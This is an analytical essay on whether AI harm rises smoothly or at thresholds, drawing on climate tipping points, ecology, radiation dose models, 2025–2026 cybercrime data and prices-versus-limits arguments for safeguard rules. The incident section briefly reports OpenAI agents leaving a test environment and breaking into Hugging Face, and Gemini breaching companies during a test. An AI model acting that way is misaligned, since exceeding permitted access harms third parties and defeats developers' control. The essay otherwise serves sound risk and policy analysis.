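| Warming | Original quadratic | Quadratic with the new anchor | Logistic |
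|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 0.1% | 2% | 3% |
| 1.3°C | 0.5% | 14% | 16% |
| 2.5°C | 2% | 50% | 77% |
| 3.5°C | 4% | 98% | 97% |

At 3.5°C, the new anchor raises the loss from 4% to 98%, whereas replacing the new quadratic with the logistic changes it by only one percentage point. The choice of function matters more at intermediate temperatures, where the two differ by up to 27 points. But moving the anchor multiplies the quadratic's loss by 25 at every temperature, because 2.5 is five times 0.5 and the quadratic squares that ratio.

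Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, answer that most of their analysis doesn't use the nonmarket curve. They also point out that the 1.4% is only the damage added by tipping points, and that total damage from climate change is much larger. They agree that their figures are probably too low, since the literature leaves out some tipping points, some kinds of harm and some links between tipping points. The new anchor seems to be based on the assumption that all American environmental spending in the 1990s was about climate change.

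If the new anchor were right, nonmarket damage would already be worth about 15% of income at 1.3°C, roughly today's warming, and a loss that large would probably have been widely noticed. The original anchor isn't well supported either, because nobody had observed a world 2.5°C warmer.

The objection to the quadratic form is weaker than it looks, because in the main analysis the tipping happens inside the eight separate models and the quadratic only summarises the average result. That average can be smooth even if every collapse is abrupt. The objection is stronger if someone reads the fitted curve as a forecast of the single path the real world will take.

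Estimates of harm from AI depend on their anchors in the same way. If Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion in added cybercrime scales with their baseline, uncertainty in that baseline alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. A model's completion rate on the simulated attack, which determines the estimate's shape, matters far less.

### A dispute over the term "tipping point"

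Climate researchers also disagree about whether to use the term "tipping point." The review *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (2026) gives a strict definition that goes back to a 2008 paper by Lenton and others. A tipping point is a critical value of some controlling quantity, such as temperature, beyond which a tiny push causes a large change.

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that many of the usual examples of tipping points don't fit the term. Ice sheets melt irreversibly, but not abruptly on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice, the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed, seems to shrink in proportion to the forces that warm the planet, with no runaway feedback. Other researchers have stretched the term to cover electric cars and food waste.

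Even the Atlantic currents, a classic example of a system with a threshold, may not have a fixed one. One review put the threshold between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming, with low confidence. In certain climate models, the currents collapse in some runs but not in others, even though greenhouse gases follow the same path. If the real Atlantic behaves like these models, it has no single critical temperature for research to find.

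Kopp and colleagues also worry that people mistake political targets for physical thresholds. Governments chose 1.5°C as a limit on cumulative harm, and scientists have not found anything special about that temperature. But interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that many participants in international climate negotiations confused such targets with tipping points. People who expect a catastrophe at exactly 1.5°C may call for drastic emergency measures or give up hope. They may also stop trusting scientists if the world passes 1.5°C and nothing dramatic happens.

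There is little evidence for these effects on the public, and Kopp and colleagues partly concede this by presenting several of them as hypotheses to test. They cite *Tipping points ahead?* (Formanski and colleagues, 2022), an experiment in which people received information about gradual climate change, about tipping points, or neither. The two kinds of information made no significant difference to how controllable people thought climate change was. This counts somewhat against both the fear that talk of tipping points causes fatalism and the hope that it spurs people to act.

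Lenton told Grist that, in his experience, the term helps people understand the risks. He was sad that climate researchers would rather argue with each other than work together against organised opponents.

In their preprint *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) propose keeping the idea of tipping but defining a tipping event instead of a tipping point. A tipping event must be a lasting, disproportionate change that comes from a self-amplifying feedback. To test for one, researchers first work out how the system would have changed if it had responded in proportion to the forces acting on it. The system has tipped if it departs from that prediction, settles into a different pattern for at least as long as the transition took, and does so because of a known feedback.

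Under this definition, an abrupt change isn't a tipping event if the system only responded in proportion to an abrupt push. If cybercrime rose suddenly after the release of a much stronger AI model, but only in proportion to the gain in capability, that would not be tipping. It would be tipping if crime then kept growing without any further improvement in the models, for example because criminals used their profits to pay for more attacks.

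Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *ESD Ideas*, stress that a climate system doesn't automatically tip when it crosses a critical threshold. A slow system may recover if the temperature falls back below the threshold soon enough.

### A search for thresholds in ecosystems

In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and eight colleagues looked for thresholds in 36 datasets from field experiments and observations, containing 4,601 results. Each result compared an ecosystem under some pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or the loss of species, with a similar ecosystem without it. The researchers measured the response as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two ecosystems' measurements, so if warming halves the plant mass on a plot, the response is ln(0.5), or −0.69.

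In 23 of the 36 datasets, they found that the responses changed as the pressure increased. They then looked for two signs of a threshold. First, if ecosystems tip at different pressures, the responses should spread out once some have tipped and others haven't. The spread changed significantly in eight datasets, but the pattern fit a threshold in only three (changes in land use that affected mammals, warming that affected corals, and fertiliser that affected soil microbes). Second, the responses should form two separate clusters, one for ecosystems that had tipped and one for those that hadn't, but this didn't happen in any dataset.

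When the team combined all the data, the spread widened only in the top 3.5% of the range of pressures. They called this a sledgehammer effect, because almost anything changes under enough pressure. Even very weak pressures sometimes coincided with more than fivefold changes. The researchers concluded that most ecosystems respond gradually but with wide variation, and that ecologists should stop expecting to find thresholds that can guide policy.

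The main objection is that noise in the data can hide thresholds, and the team's own simulations support it. The team created artificial data with known thresholds and added random noise. Their tests found the thresholds when there was no noise, but the search for two clusters failed with only moderate noise.

By a rough calculation, that test could find a threshold only if crossing it changed the response by a factor of about five or more. Two bell curves of equal size and width have two separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In the combined data, responses to even the weakest pressures often reached a fivefold change. If those responses followed a bell curve around zero, with one in twenty beyond fivefold, the standard deviation would be about 0.82 on the logarithmic scale, and the centres would have to be about 1.64 apart, or a factor of about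 five. A threshold at which an ecosystem suddenly lost half of its plants would therefore leave a single broad hump in the data.

Other ecologists replied that many individual ecosystems have clearly switched from one state to another, and that combining cases with different thresholds would probably blur them. The experiments may also have been too short, since they rarely lasted more than some tens of generations of the organisms involved. *Special feature* (2021), an overview of studies that use sediments and other long records, finds several past cases in which ecosystems reorganised after a change in their environment. Hillebrand's team had already argued that if researchers can always blame the absence of a threshold on too short a study, they can never test whether it exists.

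The two sides are closer on policy than this exchange suggests. Both accept that it is usually uncertain where a threshold lies. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* (2020) describes one attempt to set a global limit for biodiversity loss, which put the boundary somewhere between 30% and 90% of the original number of individuals, a range too wide to be of much use. The critics argue that a safe limit can reflect how much change people are willing to accept, and that merely knowing a threshold exists somewhere can make people more careful. In the idw press release *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warns that people who wait for clear tipping points may overlook small changes that add up, because their idea of a healthy ecosystem shifts along the way.

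A smooth record of AI incidents across many companies would therefore be weak evidence against thresholds at individual companies. So a rule that applies only once a threshold is visible might never apply, even if thresholds are common.

### Radiation and harm in proportion to dose

Regulators in most countries assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose of radiation, however small the dose. This is the linear no-threshold model. In its usual form,

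cancer rate = background rate × (1 + β·d)

where d is the dose in grays (a measure of the energy that the body absorbs per kilogram) and β is the relative increase per gray. Half the dose causes half the extra risk, and no dose above zero is completely safe.

Radiation sickness, by contrast, has a threshold, at a dose somewhat under one gray received in a short time. It occurs when radiation kills many cells at once, and a person who loses only a few doesn't notice. Cancer can start from damage to a single cell, so even a tiny dose could have a tiny chance of causing it. Radiation therefore has a threshold for one kind of harm and perhaps none for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether radiation in general has one.

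Critics of the linear model reply that cells repair damage all the time. If they can repair all the damage below a certain dose, cancer has a threshold too. Regulators have long assumed a threshold for most toxic chemicals that don't cause cancer. They take the highest dose that has no visible effect on animals and divide it by a safety factor, often 100. But whether an effect is visible depends partly on how many animals the researchers test. If none of 50 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be almost 6%.

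### Adding to a process that already causes harm

Harm can be roughly proportional to dose even if every individual has a threshold. Crump, Hoel, Langley and Peto made this argument for cancer in 1976. It applies when a new exposure adds to a process that is already harming some people.

Suppose each person falls ill once the total burden on their body passes a personal threshold. Everyone already carries a background burden b, and F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below x. A new dose d then makes an additional share of people ill:

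F(b + d) − F(b) ≈ f(b)·d

Here f(b) is the density of thresholds at the background level b. For a small dose d, the added harm is proportional to d as long as some people are already close to their thresholds. The dose affects only those people, and doubling it affects about twice as many.

In this example, people's thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A background burden of 70 makes 6.7% of people ill before the new dose.

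| New dose | Extra people ill, background of 70 | Extra people ill, no background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 1.4% | under 0.001% |
| 4 | 3.0% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 9.2% | under 0.001% |

Both columns describe the same people with the same thresholds. With the background, harm starts at once and rises almost in a straight line. Without it, doses up to 10 appear safe, and an observer would reasonably conclude that there is a threshold.

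The argument works only if the new exposure adds to the same process as the background. If a chemical causes liver damage in a completely different way from alcohol, the damage from drinking doesn't bring anyone closer to the chemical's threshold. Even when the argument works, it gives only the shape of the curve and not its slope, which may be too small to matter.

### Nuclear workers and the American rules

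For a long time, the main evidence on radiation and cancer came from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who received their doses all at once. Studies of nuclear workers are more relevant to regulators, because workers receive small doses over many years. One of the largest, INWORKS, combines the records of about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. Its 2023 results include 28,089 deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and similar tissues).

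The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval from 27% to 77%. At that rate, a worker with a total dose of 0.02 grays has a risk about 1% higher than normal. When the researchers included only doses below 0.1 grays, the estimated slope was about twice as steep, though less certain. If there were a threshold near 0.1 grays, that slope should have been close to zero. Smoking could have distorted the result, but leaving out lung cancer changed it only modestly.

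The study can't rule out a threshold at much lower doses, and probably no study could. Suppose researchers compare two groups of equal size, one exposed to the dose and one not, in a population where 25% of people die of cancer anyway and the risk rises by 50% per gray. For the expected difference to be twice its standard error, each group needs about 9,600 people if the dose is 0.1 grays. At a tenth of that dose, 0.01 grays, each group needs a hundred times as many people, or about 960,000.

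Yet the answer matters when many people receive a small dose. With the same figures, 0.001 grays for each of a million people would cause 125 additional cancer deaths under the linear model and none if there were a threshold at 0.01 grays. About 250,000 of the million would die of cancer anyway, and that number would vary by more than 400 through chance alone, so nobody could detect the 125 additional deaths or rule them out.

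American regulators have therefore had to choose an assumption. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets fixed dose limits and also requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits. The second requirement makes most sense under the linear model, in which every reduction in dose prevents some harm. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the model.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider its use of the linear model. His executive order says that the model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads to absurd results, such as protecting people from doses below natural levels. The order tells the NRC to consider adopting fixed limits instead, and sets deadlines of February 2026 for proposed rules and November 2026 for final ones.

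The order treats how harm varies with dose and where to set the limit as one question. Fixed limits, like capability thresholds, can mark a tolerable risk even when harm rises smoothly. The cost of protection is a reasonable argument for relaxing the rules at very low doses, whether or not the linear model is exactly right.

### What carries over to AI

The argument about background harm probably carries over best to AI. Cybercrime already does enormous damage, so many attacks must be close to the line between failure and success. A slightly better AI system helps some of them succeed. The added harm should therefore start with the first small improvements and grow roughly in proportion to them, and there is no reason to expect any low level of capability to be safe.

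Biological attacks, with almost no past successes, are more like the column without a background. Most potential attackers are probably far from being able to carry one out, so small improvements in AI might add almost no harm for years, until capability approaches the first attackers' thresholds. The same may be true of the new kinds of cyberattack in OpenAI's definition of Critical capability, since no existing process is close to producing them. As with radiation, one AI system could have a threshold for some harms and none for others.

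Capability has no unit like the gray or the degree, but this weakens the argument less than it seems to. On almost any smooth scale, halving a very small improvement roughly halves the harm it adds. But the next model may be too large an improvement for this to hold.

The lack of repeated events is a more serious obstacle. Hillebrand's team compared each of thousands of disturbed ecosystems with an undisturbed one, and INWORKS covered tens of thousands of deaths. Catastrophic misuse of AI has no such record, and there is no world without AI to serve as a control. Data on common crimes such as fraud will come, but researchers will have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes crime. Blaming AI for all of the growth in fraud would repeat the mistake that Dietz and colleagues accuse Keen and colleagues of making with environmental spending.

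Physical hazards also don't have goals, so a flood doesn't adapt when a coastal town builds a wall. Attackers change tactics when defenders close a gap, and defenders use AI too. A damage function for AI measured in one year may therefore be wrong the next, even if capability hasn't changed, whereas an individual's chance of cancer at a given radiation dose is much more stable.

Kopp and colleagues' warning about 1.5°C applies to AI with little change. People who expect disaster as soon as AI reaches OpenAI's Critical level may decide the danger was exaggerated if none follows the release of GPT-6 Astra.

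An overshoot may be harder to undo with AI than with the climate. An ice sheet responds so slowly that a few decades above its critical temperature might not destroy it, if the world then cools. But a developer can't take back copies of a model that people have already downloaded, even if it discovers the danger the day after release.

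## Whether recorded harm has followed capability so far

Cybercrime produces thousands of recorded events a year, which makes it the best place to test a damage function for AI against recorded harm. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack. If damage rises sharply near that level of capability, the crime figures should have risen sharply since then. Several counts reached record highs in the second half of the year, but most of them had also made large jumps before any model could complete the attack, and the most direct measure of losses doesn't yet cover 2026.

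### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has the longest series. It received 288,000 complaints in 2015, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*, and 1,008,597 in 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). Complaints grew by an average of about 13% a year over that period. They grew faster in 2025, by 17%, but growth has always been uneven, with a spike during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reported losses grew by 26% in 2025, from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion.

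The FBI's report on 2025 was its first with a section on AI. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) gives 22,364 AI-related complaints and losses of almost $893 million, about 4% of the total. Victims often can't tell whether a voice or message came from an AI system, so these figures leave out some AI fraud. They also include some frauds that would have happened without AI, which makes it hard to tell how much harm AI added.

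Recorded losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, clearly understate the actual losses. The FBI recorded more than 3,600 complaints but only $32.3 million in losses, and Security Point Break (2026) explains that many victims leave out downtime and repair costs.

The bigger problem is that these figures, which the FBI published in April 2026, end in December 2025, so they can't show any effect of the spring models. Insurance claims could eventually give a better measure, since they record money paid out, but large claims can take months to settle and many victims have no insurance.

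### Ransomware before and after the spring models

Ransomware gangs list their victims on public "leak sites" to pressure them, and security companies count the listings within weeks. The table shows the counts by Check Point Research, a security company's research group.

| Quarter | Victims listed | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1,592 | |
| October to December 2025 | 2,416 | +52% |
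| January to March 2026 | 2,122 | −12% |
| April to June 2026 | 2,139 | +1% |
| July to September 2026 | 2,830 | +32% |

Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) found that the number of ransomware victims barely changed in the quarter when the new models appeared. The number reached a record in the next quarter, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). But it had risen even faster at the end of 2025, when no model could finish the simulated attack, from the 1,592 victims reported in Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* (2025).

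A single gang can also distort a quarter's victim count. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) attributes about 390 of the 2,285 victims in early 2025 to Cl0p, which had exploited a flaw in widely used file-transfer software. In July 2026, a group called DeadLock published most of its victims in one batch, apparently from older cases.

Other trackers disagree about the size of the latest rise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that Comparitech counted 27% more attacks than in the previous quarter, while the magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports that Nord Security found an increase of 8.6%. All of these trackers count attacks that criminals claim, and victims had confirmed only 247 of Comparitech's 2,627.

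The security company NCC Group counted 1,049 ransomware attacks in October 2026, 23% more than in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026) quotes NCC Group's view that this was "likely an early indicator of a new cyber environment". The monthly rise is poor evidence for that, because NCC Group (2025) recorded a 41% rise in the previous October. The rise over the year is stronger evidence, because the count was 77% higher than the 594 attacks of October 2025.

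AI is probably part of the explanation. Infobae's *Hackers sin experiencia usan IA para armar bandas de secuestro de datos* (2026), which retells a WIRED newsletter, reports that researchers traced one new gang to an inexperienced teenager who had collected more than $800,000 in under two weeks. The number of active gangs rose from 91 to 117 in one quarter, and the ten largest accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% at the start of the year. We would expect this if AI were bringing many low-skill attackers over their individual thresholds. But NCC Group warns that experienced criminals may be behind some of the new names, and Nord Security has a different explanation. It thinks that police action held the numbers down in 2025, and that gangs can now hit more victims because many of them steal data without encrypting it.

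Ransomware gangs can take in less money even as they hit more victims. The average ransom payment fell by 45% in a quarter, to just over $1 million. If the share of victims who paid had stayed the same, 32% more victims and 45% smaller payments would mean 27% less ransom in total. The median payment rose over the same period, from about $150,000 to $400,000, so the average must have fallen because there were fewer very large payments. Ransom is only part of the harm, because a company that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems.

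### Software flaws and their exploitation

The steepest of the new curves counts disclosed software flaws rather than harm. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google research covered in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Defenders found many of these flaws. Google's own staff, for example, reported 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in its Chrome browser in July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Some of the growth comes from old records added by two of the organisations that catalogue flaws, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) points out.

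Flaws that attackers have exploited are closer to harm, and these have increased too. Google recorded 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 10.5 a month. The security company VulnCheck uses a broader definition and had added 1,363 by November 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) gives VulnCheck's total for 2025 as 884, which was 15% more than in 2024. In early December, Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) put disclosed flaws 114% above the total for 2025 and exploits 70% above.

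Exploitation has sped up, though by less than disclosure. The timing is less clear because averages for the whole of 2026 combine the months before and after April. In July the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no rise, and one security specialist told Bloomberg that the numbers did not "back up the doom and gloom prophets", a judgment that now looks premature.

The best monthly evidence for a late jump is the count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives an average of 11 a month for January to August and 22 for August alone, which implies an average of about nine for the other months. If exploits were independent events, a gap that large would rarely occur by chance. But exploits tend to come in campaigns, and Google warns in ITPro's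 *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that vendors' schedules and bursts of activity can easily shift such small monthly counts.

### Single events and new kinds of harm

Some of the most discussed evidence comes from individual incidents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had breached a few of them. In 2026, AI companies' own agents also caused incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bloomberg reported that the breach took hours and would probably have taken people weeks. In September, the news site The Record ran a headline about Google's Gemini breaching three companies during a security test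 (Greig, 2026).

These events show that certain kinds of harm are possible. The espionage campaign showed that an AI system can carry out most of a real intrusion. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, so a count of criminals would not include the source of the agents' break-ins. These break-ins add a new term to the formula for expected harm, and the number of attempts in that term depends on how developers run their tests.

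Recorded incidents can't establish the shape of a damage curve, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed or went unnoticed. Even with perfect detection, one event in a year is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true average anywhere from one event every 40 years to more than five a year. Detection is far from perfect, and Anthropic could see the espionage campaign because the attackers used its service. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes an attack system that ran on the operator's own copies of several models. Google found that system because a server had been left exposed.

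Claims that an attack is the first of its kind are also hard to assess. Researchers described a July campaign called JadePuffer as probably the first ransomware attack driven completely by AI. In November, the researchers WIRED consulted said that fully automated ransomware did not exist yet. The two groups presumably define full automation differently, so a chart of "firsts" would partly reflect the definitions used.

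### Restricted release and slow adoption

The crime figures reflect the models attackers can use, which may be well behind the best model. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and that OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders. AISI expects that such capabilities may spread over time. A test of the damage function should therefore use the date when criminals got a model that could complete the simulated attack, rather than the date when a model first completed it. That date differs from one criminal to the next.

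Adoption takes time even when access is open. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI depend on how fast people and organisations change the way they work, and that they change much more slowly than new models appear. Factories, for example, had to be redesigned around electric motors, so they took decades to get the full benefit.

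Criminals don't have to satisfy compliance departments, and in some ways they move faster than ordinary businesses. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But criminals resemble ordinary businesses in how they use AI. Investigators recovered 8,257 AI messages about 62 organisations from seven exposed servers belonging to ransomware affiliates. The affiliates had spent more than $23,920 on commercial models, including Kimi K3, which had completed AISI's simulated attack once in ten attempts. Judging by the logs, a person approved every step. The gangs had little reason to reorganise their work because ransomware was already profitable.

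When adoption is slow, recorded harm can rise smoothly even if the damage function is a step. Suppose that a model makes a new crime possible overnight, and that half of the remaining potential criminals take it up every nine months. Recorded harm would reach 37% of its final level after six months, 60% after a year and 84% after two years.

### Attack and defence over time

Defenders use the same systems, and they often get them first. Mozilla used Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to find and fix 271 bugs for one version of Firefox. Microsoft credits language models with finding most of the security flaws it has recently discovered. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), attackers were already exploiting only one of the flaws Microsoft fixed in October.

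Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe worked out in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) what happens when both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, growing investment first favours the attacker and later the defender. For software, the reason is easy to see in a stripped-down version. Suppose attackers and defenders search the same program independently, and each side finds a share q of the flaws. Attackers can use the flaws that they have found and defenders have not, which is q × (1 − q). If users install only a share s of the fixes in time, attackers can use

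q × (1 − s·q)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if users install every fix in time | Usable by attackers if users install half of the fixes in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 25% | 19% | 22% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 75% | 19% | 47% |
| 95% | 5% | 50% |

With prompt fixes, harm peaks when attackers and defenders each find half of the flaws, then falls nearly to zero as capability keeps growing. It starts to fall only if users install more than half of the fixes before attackers strike.

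That condition may not hold. Companies have to test updates before installing them, and Microsoft alone has issued around a thousand or more a month this autumn. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google thinks most of the growth in exploitation comes from flaws vendors had already disclosed, and that attackers may be using AI to turn those disclosures into working attacks. In February, a flaw that a defensive AI agent had found in remote-access software was under attack within four days of its disclosure. The model also assumes a fixed stock of flaws, but programmers keep writing new ones, often with AI.

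Exploitation is increasing in the 2026 figures. This fits the rising part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, but it would equally fit a curve that keeps rising.

### What the record rules out

For common cybercrime, the record rules out two extreme damage functions. In the first, harm stays at zero until models can complete a long attack on their own. Harm began before then, even if AI really caused only a small part of the $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025. In the second, harm jumps by a very large amount as soon as a new best model exists. If Mythos Preview's arrival had immediately doubled ransomware, Check Point would have counted over 4,000 victims in the second quarter instead of 2,139.

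Normal variation between quarters could easily hide a smaller jump. Anterola and colleagues' estimate for a publicly available model of that strength amounts to 14% more cybercrime. Check Point's count changed by more than that in two of the four quarters from October 2025 to September 2026, including one before Mythos Preview was announced. A jump could also come later, as criminals gain access and learn, and the record third quarter might be the start of one.

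The figures also cannot distinguish the smooth shapes from each other. Check Point's count of victims rose by a third between the first and third quarters of 2026. If it kept rising by the same number every half-year, it would reach about 4,950 in the first quarter of 2028. If it kept growing by the same percentage, it would reach about 6,700, and if the rise was a single small step, it would stay near 2,830. All three paths fit the two existing counts. Later figures could distinguish them only if police action, payment rates and the gangs' habits affected the count less than they do now.

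We can also learn little about rare, severe attacks from common crime, because they may involve different attackers and skills. Biology has no series of events to test.

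## How the shape of the curve should affect safeguard rules

A safeguard rule has to work even when nobody knows where the danger begins. Suppose that harm jumps at one level of capability and that the jump causes a loss of 1,000 units. The jump is equally likely to lie anywhere between 4 and 8 on some scale of capability. Expected harm is then the loss multiplied by the chance that capability has passed the jump:

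expected harm at x = 1,000 × (x − 4) / 4, for x between 4 and 8

This gives an expected harm of 250 at a capability of 5, 500 at 6 and 750 at 7. Expected harm rises in a straight line, although actual harm can only be zero or 1,000. Harm that grows gradually, by 250 with every unit of capability, has the same curve.

### What a safe record means

People can notice gradual harm and respond to it, because it already amounts to 25 units at a capability of 4.1 and 100 units at 4.4. They get no warning if harm jumps from zero to the full loss.

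A safe record also means something different in the two cases. In the threshold case, the first unit of added capability has a 25% chance of containing the jump. If capability passes 6 without a loss, the jump must lie between 6 and 8, so the risk of the next unit is 50%. If it reaches 7 safely, the risk of the next unit is 100%. The risk of the next step rises with each success, but people who judge by the record will probably become more confident.

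How fast the risk rises depends on what people believed beforehand. If they thought there was only a 50% chance that a jump existed at all, a safe passage to 6 raises the risk of a jump in the next unit from 12.5% to 17%, even though it lowers the chance that any jump lies ahead from 50% to 33%.

Two damage functions with the same expected curve can call for different decisions. Suppose each unit of capability brings a benefit of 300, and a catastrophic loss would end all further progress. If harm is gradual, each unit causes harm of 250, so it is worth continuing to 8. If harm comes in one jump, the first unit is also worth taking because its expected harm is 250. But after reaching 5 safely, the expected harm from the next unit is 333, so it is better to stop.

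A safe record is weaker evidence that a model is harmless when safeguards were in place. If a developer gives a model only to vetted customers and nothing happens, that is little evidence about what would happen if anyone could use it. A short record is also weak evidence, because attackers may still be learning to use the model. If they need a year to make full use of it and a new model appears every three months, four more models will be out by the time the first one's record is complete.

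There is some reason to expect warnings before AI causes major harm through cybercrime. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that minor harms will probably come first, because attackers will use AI on easy flaws in weak systems before they manage difficult flaws in strong ones. Companies and governments already have ways to report such incidents, so a cyber rule can take recorded harm into account. Biology has no comparable series of small attacks, so a rule that waited for one might not take effect before a catastrophe.

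### Fixed limits and prices

Economists have studied a similar choice for pollution, where a regulator can either set a limit or charge a price, such as a tax. The standard result comes from Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which assumes that the regulator doesn't know exactly what it will cost firms to pollute less. A limit fixes the amount of pollution but leaves the cost uncertain. Under a tax, firms cut pollution until the next cut would cost more than the tax, so the amount of pollution depends on how expensive the cuts turn out to be.

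Write b for how fast the damage from one more unit of pollution rises, c for how fast the cost of one more cut rises, and σ² for the variance of that cost. The advantage of the price over the limit is then approximately

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

The limit is better if b is larger than c, meaning the damage curve bends more sharply than the cost curve. With σ = 10 and c = 1, the price is better by 50 if b is 0 and by 25 if b is 0.5. The limit is better by 200 if b is 5 and by 2,450 if b is 50. In this example, the price's advantage can't exceed 50, but the limit's advantage has no maximum. Weitzman pointed out this asymmetry and thought it would lead cautious planners to prefer limits.

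His most vivid example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would efficiently find the cheapest planes. But if the price were slightly too low, too few planes would come and people would die, so it is better to order the required number of flights.

For AI, a price could be legal liability or an insurance premium that rises with risk, and a limit could be a ban on releasing models above a certain capability without specified safeguards. If safeguards cost more than expected, a developer facing a price would cut back on them a little. Where the damage function is steep, even a small cutback could cause a disaster. This is a good argument for a fixed limit when we know where the steep part is.

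The argument is much weaker if nobody knows where the steep part is. In the opening example, each extra unit of capability between 4 and 8 adds the same 250 to expected harm, so b is zero and Weitzman's formula favours a price. The right price would change with experience, though, doubling to 500 per unit once capability has passed 6 safely.

Climate policy is the usual example in arguments for prices over limits. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that five or ten years of emissions are a tiny fraction of the CO₂ already in the air, so each extra tonne in that period does about the same damage. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimate that a price on greenhouse gases yields several times the net benefits of a limit. This reasoning may not apply to AI, because AI capability could go all the way from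 low to high harm in five years.

A regulator could also combine a price with a limit. Weitzman notes that a price with a floor and a ceiling on quantities does better than either alone. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002) recommends a tax that follows the whole schedule of expected harm, which would work better than a fixed limit even if harm is nonlinear or uncertain. In 1974 Weitzman had called a complete schedule ideal but impractical, partly because circumstances would change before anyone finished it. That objection is especially strong for AI, since the next model can come out before a careful estimate of harm is finished.

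Several practical reasons favour limits over prices whatever the curve looks like. Weitzman mentions that a price works badly if measuring an exact amount is expensive but a pass-or-fail test is cheap. AI evaluators are roughly in that position. Liability deters a company too little if a catastrophe would cost more than the company is worth, because it couldn't pay for the damage. Prices also work best with many producers when one producer's extra effort can make up for another's shortfall, but strong safeguards at one AI developer don't make up for weak ones at another if criminals can choose which model to use.

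### Cooperation when the threshold is uncertain

A known threshold can help competitors cooperate, because each can see that a small shortfall would be disastrous. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tests how much this cooperation depends on knowing where the threshold is.

Researchers divided 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The students first announced non-binding plans for what they would buy. The threshold was 150 chips in some groups. In others, a computer drew it at random from a range around 150 after everyone had paid.

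Theory predicts that cooperation should collapse at a particular width of that range. When everyone else does their share, one more expensive chip costs a player a net €0.95. It raises the chance of reaching the threshold by 1 divided by the width of the range, and reaching the threshold is worth €15 to that player. The chip is therefore worth buying only if

15 / width ≥ 0.95

which means a width of at most 15.8 chips.

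| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who bought at least as much as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
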